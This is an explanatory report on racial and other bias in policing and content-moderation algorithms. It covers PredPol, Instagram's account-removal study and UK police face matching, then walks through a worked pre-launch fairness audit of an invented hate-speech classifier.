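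In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed more than five million PredPol forecasts for 38 police forces, which it had found on an unsecured server. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases. New Data Shows It Perpetuates Them* reported that the software generally targeted neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents and lower incomes. Some areas had forecasts nearly every day, while some whiter and richer ones went years with few or none. PredPol did not dispute that the forecasts were genuine, but it called the data incomplete and argued that using crimes reported by victims should keep officers' biases out of the forecasts.

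All three results can be true because each study compared the forecasts with something different. Lum and Isaac used estimated drug use, the Los Angeles trial used human analysts' choices, and The Markup used neighbourhood demographics.

Suppose a division has two neighbourhoods, one mostly Latino and one mostly white. Police have records of 60 burglaries in the first and 40 in the second, so the algorithm and the analysts both assign 60% of patrols to the first. A trial like the one in Los Angeles would find no difference between the algorithm and the analysts, and an analysis like The Markup's would find that the forecasts targeted Latino residents. If the records are complete, the patrols are proportional to the burglaries. But if each neighbourhood had 75 burglaries and residents of the white one reported fewer of them, the patrols are skewed towards the Latino one. Neither study could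 show which was the case.

PredPol defends its forecasts by pointing to its reliance on victims' reports. This limits the effect of where officers choose to look, but not the effect of differences in who calls the police. Even perfectly accurate forecasts would expose innocent residents of some neighbourhoods to more stops than innocent people elsewhere. Whether the reduction in crime justifies that burden depends on how large the reduction is and how officers behave when they arrive, and a list of forecasts doesn't show either.

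The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing costs. The company behind it, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which also sells patrol-planning software, took on its engineers and customers. A police force wanting better evidence about such software could survey residents about crimes they had not reported, which would provide an estimate of crime that doesn't depend on police records. It could also send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places to learn what officers find where the software rarely sends them.

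## How known cases came to light, and why so often late

Surveys and random patrols can reveal a bias, but somebody has to run them and act on the results. Facebook and the British Home Office each had evidence of bias in a policing algorithm well before the public heard of it, and employees or journalists revealed much of how managers responded.

### Instagram's account-removal rules

In mid-2019, a team at Facebook, which owned Instagram, tested proposed rules for software that would automatically disable accounts for offences such as hate speech and bullying. The team inferred users' race from their activity. Under the rules, users who seemed to be Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users who seemed to be white.

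Facebook employees described the study to NBC News, which published their account in July 2020. They said managers had told them to stop researching racial bias in the system and not to share the findings with colleagues, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*.

Reports differ on what happened next. Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram's Racist Algorithm* reports that Instagram dropped the proposed rules and launched a revised version, then barred employees from testing it for racial bias. The Hill's article implies that Instagram launched the system despite the finding. If Gizmodo's version is right, the 50% figure describes rules that never applied to real users, and no comparable figure is public for the rules that did. The number of people harmed is unknown and could be large or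 zero.

Facebook replied that the researchers' method was flawed, but it did not deny halting the work. Alex Schultz, a vice president, told The Hill that the company had not ignored research and had set extra standards so that employees would study bias rigorously and ethically.

The method had weaknesses. The researchers compared how often accounts were disabled, not how often they were disabled by mistake, so a difference in how often each group broke the rules could explain some of the gap. Guessing users' race also added error. If a fifth of the users in each group really belonged to the other, and the wrong guesses were random, a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.5, because (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 1.5, and the study would have understated the disparity. But it could have overstated the disparity if, for example, the team treated posts about racism as a sign that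 a user was Black and the software also tended to penalize such posts.

These are good reasons to run a better study. Facebook could have asked a sample of users about their race and had careful reviewers recheck the disabled accounts. It also had evidence that didn't depend on guessing anyone's race. According to Gizmodo, an internal chart from July 2019 compared the hate speech Facebook's software removed with the hate speech users reported. Attacks on white people made up a larger share of the removals than of the reports, and attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people a smaller share.

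Facebook hired independent auditors in 2018 to study racial issues on its platform. They say the company did not tell them the details of its research on harm to minorities, according to a *Washington Post* story carried by the Press Herald. In November 2021, more than two years after the Instagram study, the company announced that it was examining whether its platforms treated users differently by race (MPR News, *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*, 2021).

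### The police threshold

The British case is better documented because a minister had to answer questions in Parliament. The table combines dates from one of those answers, the Home Office's *Police* (2026), with reporting by Wilding and Boffey and by Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | Police start face searches on the Police National Database |
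| 2021 | The Home Office upgrades the software |
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than men, and differences between racial groups |
| March 2024 | The National Physical Laboratory gives the Home Office draft findings of bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and raise the threshold |
| October 2024 | The chiefs reverse the change, and ministers learn of the bias |
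| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes an updated version |

The police had a serious argument for reversing the change. According to documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once-effective tactic was now of little benefit. They also argued that the bias posed little risk because people make the final decision about an arrest. An operator can discard a false lead in minutes, whereas a missed match might leave a burglar free or a dead person unidentified.

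However, the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost. Out of 1,000 searches, 560 returned a candidate at the old threshold and 140 at the new one. Suppose all 140 were correct and the new threshold found 90% of the people who were in the database. Then about 156 people were in it, and the old threshold would have found 154 of them if it found 99%. With the higher threshold, the police would have missed 14 correct matches, and about 400 searches that had returned only the wrong people would have returned no one.

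If most of the images were instead blurry, and the new threshold found only a quarter of the people who were in the database, then 560 of the people searched for were in it, and all 420 lost results could have been correct. The truth is probably between these extremes. Police could have narrowed the range by rerunning searches from solved cases, in which they already knew who the person was, at both thresholds.

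They could also have tried a threshold between the two. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a setting of 0.85 kept over 97% of correct matches and produced few false ones for any group, although real images are lower in quality than the laboratory's. According to the Home Office's later parliamentary answer of 25 March, *Police* (2026), a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

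Police ran roughly 300,000 searches between the reversal and the publication of the results. In that period the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The Home Office later asked the same inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

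The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only the week before the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's findings. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025) describes this as disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) complained that officials had known of the failures "for some time" without telling the communities affected. On publication, the Home Office announced that it had acted on the findings but did not mention that police had raised the threshold and then lowered it again. Journalists revealed this the following week.

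### Arrests after a face match

On 8 January 2026, five weeks after the Home Office published the results, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a town 100 miles away that he had never visited. A search of the national database had matched his custody photograph to CCTV footage of another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for about 10 hours.

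Alvi Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. He thought the man in the footage looked about 10 years younger, with lighter skin and no beard (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). He says the officers who came to interview him said they could see from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect. His lawyer, Gould, lists other warning signs in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026), including the distance, his lack of convictions and a photograph more than four years old.

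Choudhury found out about the face match a week later, after filing a complaint. The force admitted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but maintained that it was lawful because an investigating officer had compared the images and judged that they matched. An officer told Choudhury there was no need to raise the case for wider learning, since a review of facial recognition was already under way. He is claiming damages.

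South Wales Police has paid damages to a Black man whom officers wrongly arrested over stalking offences and held for 13 hours. The software had ranked him 32nd in its list of suggested matches, so a person must have passed over 31 candidates it rated as more similar to the suspect. That makes the case at least as much a failure of human review as of the software.

Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over his 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His complaint alleges that the detective relied only on a facial recognition match, although the department's policy allows matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's conclusion, according to ID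 Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge hasn't yet decided whether Osorio's account of the investigation is true.

Two other Americans filed suits in 2026. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children (TechSpot, 2026, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*). She alleges that police in Fargo, North Dakota, treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without looking for other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

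In 2023 police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon on suspicion of trying to entice a child to leave a restaurant. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, and they used a facial recognition match to rebut his alibi. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen recent wrongful arrests linked to the technology.

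These cases are strong evidence that officers sometimes give a match far more weight than the rules allow. They are weak evidence of racial bias, because software that treated every group equally would still produce some false matches. Showing bias requires rates, and for Choudhury's case the laboratory's figures offer a rough guide. The share of false matches for Asian people that would not have happened at the white rate is:

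1 − (white false positive rate ÷ Asian false positive rate)

This comes to 73% at a threshold of 0.70 and 99% at 0.80. The bias therefore probably contributed to his arrest, but neither percentage applies to him exactly, because the real database has a different ethnic mix and the police threshold is secret.

### What delayed detection

An organisation can be late to detect a bias or late to act on one it has found. Facebook's researchers found the Instagram disparity before launch, so the delay came after detection. For the Police National Database, Home Office tests recorded differences between groups about eight years after the first searches, and publication followed more than three years after the tests.

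Part of the first delay was avoidable. Testers need photographs of volunteers whose identity and ethnicity they know, and they could have collected some in 2014. By 2022 the Metropolitan Police had a suitable set, and the laboratory tested another company's software on it that year. The Home Office didn't commission a test of the national system on those photographs until winter 2023.

The use of averages explains little of the delay here, because the laboratory separated the results by group as soon as it ran the test. Its average false positive rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 did hide large gaps between groups, and a good average may have made the earlier warning seem less urgent. The 2022 tests also found a seven-fold increase in correct matches after the upgrade, and annual searches rose from nearly 20,000 in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022.

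Missing data on race forced the researchers in the Facebook case to guess and gave the company grounds to dispute the result. The police did not have this problem in their test because the volunteers had stated their ethnicity. The British government, however, lacks a record of the consequences. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether anyone had estimated how many people police had misidentified because of the bias, the minister gave no estimate. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights then asked, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), how the Home Office tracks mistaken arrests and how many there had been.

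The Home Office's *Biometrics* (2026) states that the department was "not aware" of any arrest through mistaken identity involving live cameras in the previous year. This is reassuring only if someone would have told the department about such an arrest.

Errors in policing software often go unreported because the person arrested may not know that software was involved. Choudhury assumed that an officer's racism had led to his arrest until the force wrote to him. People who are questioned but not arrested are even less likely to find out. By contrast, when Meta blocked the #AlAqsa hashtag in 2021, anyone who searched for it could see the problem, and users soon reported it.

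Even people who know what happened to them can't see a disparity from their own case. A Black Instagram user whose account disappears can't tell whether white users lose accounts less often. Finding out requires comparing many cases, and usually only the company has the records to do that.

### What delayed action

Human review was central to the British government's defence and may have made action seem less urgent. A biased threshold looks tolerable to officials who believe that operators catch the software's mistakes. Review also shifts blame from the software to the officer. Thames Valley Police said Choudhury's arrest resulted from an officer's own judgment, and a force that records such cases as human errors will count few software errors. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national database searches by November 2025. There may have been none,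 or nobody may have recorded them as such.

Secrecy prolonged both cases by keeping the findings from people who had a duty to look for this kind of problem, such as Facebook's civil rights auditors and Britain's data protection regulator. This secrecy had a precedent. In January 2014 Britain's first biometrics commissioner heard that police were exploring plans for face searches and asked them to keep him informed. Three months later, according to Wilding, he learned that they had already uploaded 12 million photographs and that the search function had gone live five days earlier.

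There is a case for keeping draft findings confidential, since they can be wrong, and for not publishing an exact threshold, which might help people evade the software. Neither reason justifies withholding a final report from regulators for more than seven months.

The drawbacks of a fix best explain the police reversal, because the chiefs acted soon after learning of the bias and changed course only when forces complained about losing leads. Similar concerns may also have influenced Facebook. Its leaders were worried about a backlash from "conservative partners" when they rejected a plan to concentrate on the worst hate speech, according to the *Washington Post* reporting summarised by Axios. That project was separate from the Instagram study, and no public evidence shows what drawbacks a fix for Instagram would have had.

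Essex Police is a counterexample. It stopped using its live cameras after its own study found a disparity and before the regulator's audit began, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms. Essex also gave up less by stopping, because it used the cameras only on particular days, while forces across the country search the national database all the time. The comparison fits the explanation that organisations act when a fix causes little disruption, but one comparison can't establish it. The public still did not hear about the pause for about seven months.

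### Cases that never become public

Public cases may overstate how often these organisations find bias late, because a company that catches a bias before launch has little reason to announce it. Suppose companies find 100 biases, fix 90 before launch and discover the other 10 only after they have hurt people. If newspapers report all 10 late discoveries but only one of the early ones, 10 of the 11 public cases will be late, even though the companies caught 90% of the biases in time.

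This is a serious problem for databases of AI incidents, whose editors work mainly from news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which combines three of these databases, warns that they are not a complete count of the repairs organisations make privately. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, says they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, but content moderation has nothing as standardised, according to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026). If Instagram did abandon the proposed rules, its 2019 study was such a near miss, and the public knows about it only because employees spoke to a reporter.

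Some biases are never discovered, and many that are discovered late still don't become public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four stages a case must pass to enter an incident database: somebody must recognise the harm as an AI failure, somebody must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of all cases pass each stage, one in 16 gets through; if a quarter pass, one in 256 does. Under the framework, bias cases that reach the courts have a moderate chance of inclusion, well below that of a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral.

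The two kinds of omission pull in opposite directions, and their combined effect is unknown. If s is the share of public cases that came to light late, and u is the share of all cases that never become public, then the true share of late discoveries lies between:

(1 − u)s and (1 − u)s + u

Organisations discovered the bias late in 10 of the 11 public cases. If 80% of all cases are hidden, the true share of late discoveries could be anywhere from 18%, if organisations caught every hidden case early, to 98%, if they caught none early. Public cases therefore can't show that organisations usually discover bias late, but they do show that an organisation can know about a bias for a year or more without telling the people it affects. How often that happens is also unknown, because quick, quiet repairs rarely make the news.

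Incident databases would be more useful here if they recorded how each problem came to light. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children but does not classify them by how they were reported.

Recorded incident dates can also mislead. The AI Incident Database's entry on the British police software, *Incident 1305*, gives the incident date as 5 December 2025, the day after the Home Office published the results. The Home Office had received the draft findings 21 months earlier, so a researcher who relied on the database's date would miss the delay.

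## How a company can test for bias before launch

Facebook's researchers found the Instagram disparity before launch, but the company disputed whether their method was sound. A company can avoid much of that argument by agreeing on the method and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The usual starting point is the framework in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which was adapted from auditing in aviation, medicine and finance. A team of employees defines the product's purpose and possible harms, records who built it, collects the documents, tests it, and decides with the engineers what to fix. Unlike outsiders, these employees can inspect the training data and unreleased versions.

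Raji and colleagues illustrated their framework with two invented products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. Their paper explains how to organise an audit, but because the products are invented, it gives no evidence of how much bias audits catch. It also does not specify how close to equal the groups' error rates must be.

This example uses an invented American discussion site, Larkspur, and illustrative figures to show how the steps fit together. Larkspur's users write 10 million posts a week, about 3% of which are hate speech. Its new classifier would delete every post that scores above 0.80 and give the author a strike. About 1% of posts, or 100,000 a week, are in African American English (AAE).

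### Harms, rules and a pass mark

Larkspur's auditors start by writing down what the classifier will do and whom its mistakes can hurt. Wrongly deleting a post hurts its author, while missing a violation hurts the people the post attacks. The audit must therefore cover groups of authors, such as AAE speakers, and groups of targets, such as women or Jews.

The auditors then list possible failures and rank them by likelihood and severity, as aircraft engineers do. For example, deleting a harmless joke in AAE is likely and moderately harmful, while leaving up a threat against a Muslim user is rarer but much worse. The auditors may not think of every failure, so Raji and colleagues want people from marginalised groups to take part in the review.

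Next, someone outside the product team reads the policy, prompts, blocklists and code, looking for any condition that depends on a group, country or language, and for groups that have been left out. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four language models a definition of hate speech that listed sex and national origin but not immigration status. Because of that omission, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had caught without the definition. This review can't find implicit bias, so the company also has to test what the classifier does.

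The auditors also choose their error measures and acceptable gaps at this point. No imperfect classifier can satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ, so Larkspur picks the false positive rate to track harm to authors and the false negative rate to track harm to targets. No group's false positive rate may exceed other users' by more than one percentage point, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap must lie below that limit. If Larkspur required only "no significant difference", a biased classifier could pass because the auditors had tested too few posts to detect the gap.

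The one-point limit is a judgment about harm and can't be derived from statistics. If the system wrongly removes 2% of other users' permitted posts, the limit allows it to remove 3% of a group's permitted posts, a rate 50% higher.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has published illustrative audit questions for tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse material. *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) makes the false positive rate a mandatory measure. A developer that reports results on limited data without a detailed breakdown would get one point out of five. Full marks require independent checks and breakdowns by content type, language and scenario. These tools don't detect hate speech, but Larkspur could ask its own engineers the same questions.

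### Finding out who wrote the posts

A post often names the group it attacks, but rarely its author's race. Larkspur has four main ways to find out.

| Method | Main errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users | Those who answer may differ from those who don't | The company holds sensitive facts, though with consent |
| Infer race from names and places | Wrong guesses are more common for some people than others | The company guesses people's race without asking them |
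| Run a dialect model on posts | Many Black users don't write in AAE, and some other users do | Low if the company doesn't link the results to accounts |
| Pay a panel of volunteers | Panels are small, and members may write differently from usual | Low, because members agree to take part |

Self-reports are the most accurate source for an individual, but *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that the gaps in such data are often not random. At LinkedIn, only about 6% of American members have answered a voluntary survey on race, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report. LinkedIn therefore combines the answers with a method called BISG, which estimates race from surnames and places using census figures:

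Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and 0.2% of all Black Americans and 0.1% of all white Americans live in a particular district. Someone with that surname in that district has a 67% chance of being Black.

To protect privacy, LinkedIn never assigns anyone a single race. One team calculates the probabilities, and the product team holds the test results. Encryption lets them combine the two while seeing only group totals. LinkedIn also randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers. Because the two teams share the software, it cost at least ten times as much to test as comparable software run by one team. LinkedIn must also leave out residents of some states because of local privacy laws.

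Each member then counts towards every group in proportion to the probabilities:

rate for group B = Σ(probability of B × error) ÷ Σ(probability of B)

Here "error" is 1 if the system made a mistake about that member and 0 if it didn't. As in the Instagram study, uncertainty about race can hide part of a real gap. Suppose half of Larkspur's users each have a 90% chance of being Black, the other half each have a 10% chance, and all users who aren't Black are white. If the classifier wrongly flags 4% of Black users' permitted posts and 2% of white users', the error rates in the two halves are 3.8% and 2.2%. The formula gives 3.6% for Black users and 2.4% for white users, so the estimated gap is about 1.3 percentage points, while the true gap is 2.

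Dividing the 1.6-point difference between the halves by the 0.8 difference in probability gives the true gap, 2 points. But this works only if names and places are unrelated to the errors except through race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when that condition fails, inferred race can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

BISG, which estimates people's race or ethnicity from their surname and address, is likely to fail when used to test for bias. According to *STRATA* (2025), it misclassifies 15.1% of Florida voters and often labels minority voters in wealthy areas as white. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that in North Carolina, its error rate for Black voters rose by 3.7 percentage points for every additional $10,000 of neighbourhood income.

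Surname changes at marriage also make surname-based estimates of race less accurate. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter files that record self-reported race. A version of BISG that adds first names correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, partly because many women take a husband's surname. Women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race also differed politically from other women of their own race, which matters on a site where people argue about politics.

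Language models can guess a person's race more accurately than BISG. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that using Gemini 3.0 Flash instead roughly halved the link between income and errors for Black voters in three states. But a more accurate guess about an identifiable person's race is also a more serious invasion of privacy. A trusted third party could hold the data and return only totals, so the company never sees an individual's race.

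Larkspur mainly wants to know how its classifier treats a dialect, so it runs a dialect model and pays a small panel of AAE speakers to check the results. *How AI Fails* (2025) used 10,000 tweets that a dialect model had classified as AAE and 10,000 it had classified as standard English, all with more than 80% confidence. That cut-off reduces errors, but it probably favours posts with the most obvious features of the dialect. Larkspur therefore also includes posts classified with less confidence and has its panel decide which are in AAE.

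### Building the test

Test labels must come from different people than the training labels, or the test will miss any bias the two sets share. For Larkspur's test, three AAE speakers who did not label the training data read each AAE post in its thread and judge it against the written policy. Using a language model instead would be cheaper but risky. Kath and colleagues cite research in which some models labelled too much text as abusive and others too little, depending on how developers had trained them.

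Even good annotators make mistakes, which can inflate a low false positive rate. Suppose the true rate is 2%, but 1% of the posts labelled as permitted are really violations. If the classifier catches 75% of those violations, the measured rate is:

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 75% ≈ 2.7%

A second panel should therefore recheck the apparent false positives and a sample of the flags the first panel judged correct. Rechecking only the apparent false positives could lower the measured error rate but never raise it.

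Larkspur then runs swap tests. It turns 500 real posts into pairs that differ only in whether they mention Christians or Muslims. The classifier treats the two versions differently in 12 pairs, and in 10 of those it deletes only the version that mentions Muslims. If each version were equally likely to be the one deleted, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Swap tests can detect small biases because the posts in each pair are otherwise identical.

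Wang and Song ran swap tests on four models, using HateCheck sentences that were identical except for which of seven groups they named. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often described hatred of women as personal dislike. When a sentence attacked "trans people like you", Hy4 treated it as an attack on a group, but it treated the same sentence about "women like you" as an attack on an individual.

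Swap tests can't cover language that has no equivalent for other groups. Another model in the study, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 13 (10.4%) of the harmless sentences about Black people, and eight of those 13 involved reclaimed slurs. Larkspur needs real posts with reclaimed slurs, labelled by members of the communities that use them. Chance and Chang's collection is a start, but it has only about 177 reclaimed uses.

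The test set also needs friendly insults that contain no slur. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, probably because drag queens tease each other with mock rudeness. Speakers of African American English (AAE) can write equivalents of standard English posts, although these may sound less natural than real posts.

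### How many posts are enough

The number of permitted posts needed from each group depends on the gap the test should detect. If the false positive rates are p₁ and p₂, then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 2% and 4%:

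n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

Telling a rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 3,820 posts per group. To get 1,140 AAE posts from a random sample, Larkspur would need about 114,000 permitted posts. If three annotators each spent 30 seconds on every post, they would need a total of 2,850 hours. About 76,000 posts would give the same power because a random sample includes so many other posts for comparison, but labeling them would still be a lot of work. Sampling directly from likely AAE posts avoids most of this labeling.

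Suppose Larkspur labels 1,140 permitted posts in each dialect and finds 23 wrongful deletions in standard English and 46 in AAE. The rates are 2.0% and 4.0%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

2.0 ± 1.96 × √(0.0198/1,140 + 0.0387/1,140) × 100 ≈ 0.6 to 3.4 points

There is clearly a gap, but it could be above or below Larkspur's one-point limit. Verdicts this close to a limit are easily reversed. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that running the same models with different numerical settings reversed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail fairness verdicts whose interval contained the cut-off and none of the 43 whose interval did not.

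LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which makes real disparities easier to miss. For two equally precise estimates, this rule amounts to a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 5%. If Larkspur used the rule with 1,140 posts per group, it would miss a true difference between rates of 2% and 4% nearly half the time.

Larkspur can get a much more precise answer by focusing on the posts the classifier would delete, since every false positive is among them. It runs the classifier on a week of stored posts, including those its current system deleted, and has annotators label 600 of the flagged posts in each dialect.

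| | AAE | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Posts run through the classifier | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 6,000 | 4,200 |
| Wrong flags among 600 labelled | 380 | 280 |
| Estimated wrong flags in total | 3,800 | 1,960 |
| False positive rate, if 97,000 posts are permitted | 3.9% | 2.0% |

The gap is 1.9 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 2.2, so the classifier fails. The labelling takes about 30 hours. To estimate how much hate speech the classifier misses, Larkspur also has to label a sample of unflagged posts.

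These calculations assume independent posts, but one person's posts tend to resemble each other. If each panel member contributes m posts, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between errors on the same person's posts. With 10 posts each and a correlation of 0.05, Larkspur needs about 1,650 posts from 165 people instead of 1,140 from 114.

### Combinations of groups and false alarms

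Larkspur should also test combinations of traits, since the British police software did far worse on Black women than on Black men. But six ethnic groups, three genders and four religions make 72 combinations, many of them tiny. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that some groups are too small for a test to detect any disparity. If the classifier wrongly deletes 2% of permitted posts, a group with 50 permitted posts would lose one on average, so losing none wouldn't show that the classifier favours it.

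A test that finds no problem can also be weak evidence that none exists. If the classifier makes no mistakes on n posts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 3% for 100 posts. Merging groups increases statistical power but can hide differences between them. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members in one test, so an advantage for one of these groups could have hidden harm to another.

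Testing all 72 combinations at the 5% level would produce between three and four false alarms on average, even if the classifier treated everyone equally. Larkspur could divide the 5% threshold by 72, but it would then need about 2,600 posts per group to detect a gap between 2% and 4%. A less strict approach is to limit the share of flagged groups that are false alarms, as *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does.

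In a pre-launch audit, it is probably better to retest groups with suspicious results on new posts, because missing a real bias would get users' posts wrongly removed, which is worse than the extra labelling a false alarm requires. A group with no real disparity would fail two independent tests at the 5% level only once in 400 times.

### What each threshold costs

An audit at one threshold can be out of date as soon as a manager changes the setting, so Larkspur tests every threshold it might use.

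| Threshold | False positive rate, standard English | False positive rate, AAE | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.1% | 8.6% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 45% |

Only a threshold of 0.90 meets the one-point limit, with a gap of 0.6 points. But AAE speakers would still have permitted posts deleted almost twice as often as others. The site would wrongly delete about 127,000 fewer posts a week than at 0.80 but leave up 60,000 more hateful ones. Larkspur must also count the missed hateful posts by the group they target, because a higher threshold could expose one group to most of the extra abuse.

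Raising the threshold only for AAE would protect harmless posts in that dialect, but it would also leave up more abuse written in it, much of which may be aimed at other Black users. It would also require code that applies a different rule to one group, which may be unlawful.

### Choosing a remedy

If biased labels caused the gap, relabelling deals with the cause. Having three AAE speakers each label 20,000 training posts, at 30 seconds per post, would take 500 hours in total. Larkspur would then have to retrain the classifier and test it on posts the engineers haven't seen.

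Reweighting takes less work. Engineers make permitted posts in African American English count for more in training. This can't correct wrong labels, and counting each of 200 posts ten times still gives the classifier only 200 distinct examples. Reweighting may also increase errors for other users.

Changing the policy wording is easy if the system reads its policy from a prompt, but it may not reduce the bias. When Wang and Song added a definition that listed sex as a protected trait, Hy4's extra misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. A company that buys its classifier may not be able to do this. Chance and Chang could steer some products through the prompt, but not Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard.

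If people review the posts a classifier flags, the audit has to test the reviewers as well, because they can reduce errors for both AAE speakers and other users and still widen the relative disparity between them. At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier would flag about 420,000 posts a week, and checking each for 30 seconds would take about 100 full-time reviewers. Suppose they correct 80% of the mistakes in standard English but only 60% of those in AAE. The false positive rates would fall to 0.4% and 1.6%, and the gap would shrink from 1.9 percentage points to 1.2. But AAE speakers would then lose permitted posts four times as often as other users, up from twice as often.

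Larkspur can also decide not to launch, an option that Raji and colleagues include. This leaves the existing system in place, so the auditors should test that too. If that system is an old word filter that wrongly deletes 5% of permitted AAE posts and 3% of others, the failed classifier would still be an improvement for both groups. A manager might then reasonably make an exception to the limit, but should sign a written explanation. Raji and colleagues recommend keeping all these records in one file so that others can reconstruct who knew what and when.

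### From silent running to full launch

Suppose relabelling reduces the false positive rates to 2.3% for AAE and 1.6% for standard English. The gap is 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 0.9, so the classifier passes. Larkspur then runs it on every new post for two weeks, recording which posts it would have deleted but taking no action against the posts or their authors. Annotators check samples from each group, as before.

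A silent run can expose problems that stored posts don't, such as errors during a sudden news event or a bug that cuts off the surrounding thread. The social network X similarly told Ofcom that evaluation should be continuous and use the actual service instead of a hypothetical one. Larkspur has to score posts before its current system deletes any, or the run will leave out many of the hardest cases. A silent run can't show how users react to deletions, whether strikes accumulate unfairly or whether appeals work.

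Larkspur next turns the classifier on for a random 1% of accounts, then 10%, 50% and finally all of them. It selects accounts rather than posts because strikes build up over time. In the first stage, the classifier screens about 1,000 AAE posts a week, of which 970 are permitted. At the tested rate of 2.3%, it should wrongly delete about 22 of those permitted posts a week. If the true rate is 4%, it will wrongly delete about 39, compared with nearly 3,900 a week after a full launch.

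Before the first stage, the company sets a stopping rule that it will switch the classifier off if reviewers find 35 or more wrongful deletions of AAE posts in a week. If the true error rate is 2.3%, this will happen by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. If it is 4%, the rule has about a 75% chance of being triggered in the first week. The rule would be less reliable if errors clustered on one person's posts. Larkspur also names one person who can switch the classifier off without asking the product team, because otherwise the people whose launch is at risk would have to agree that the rule applies.

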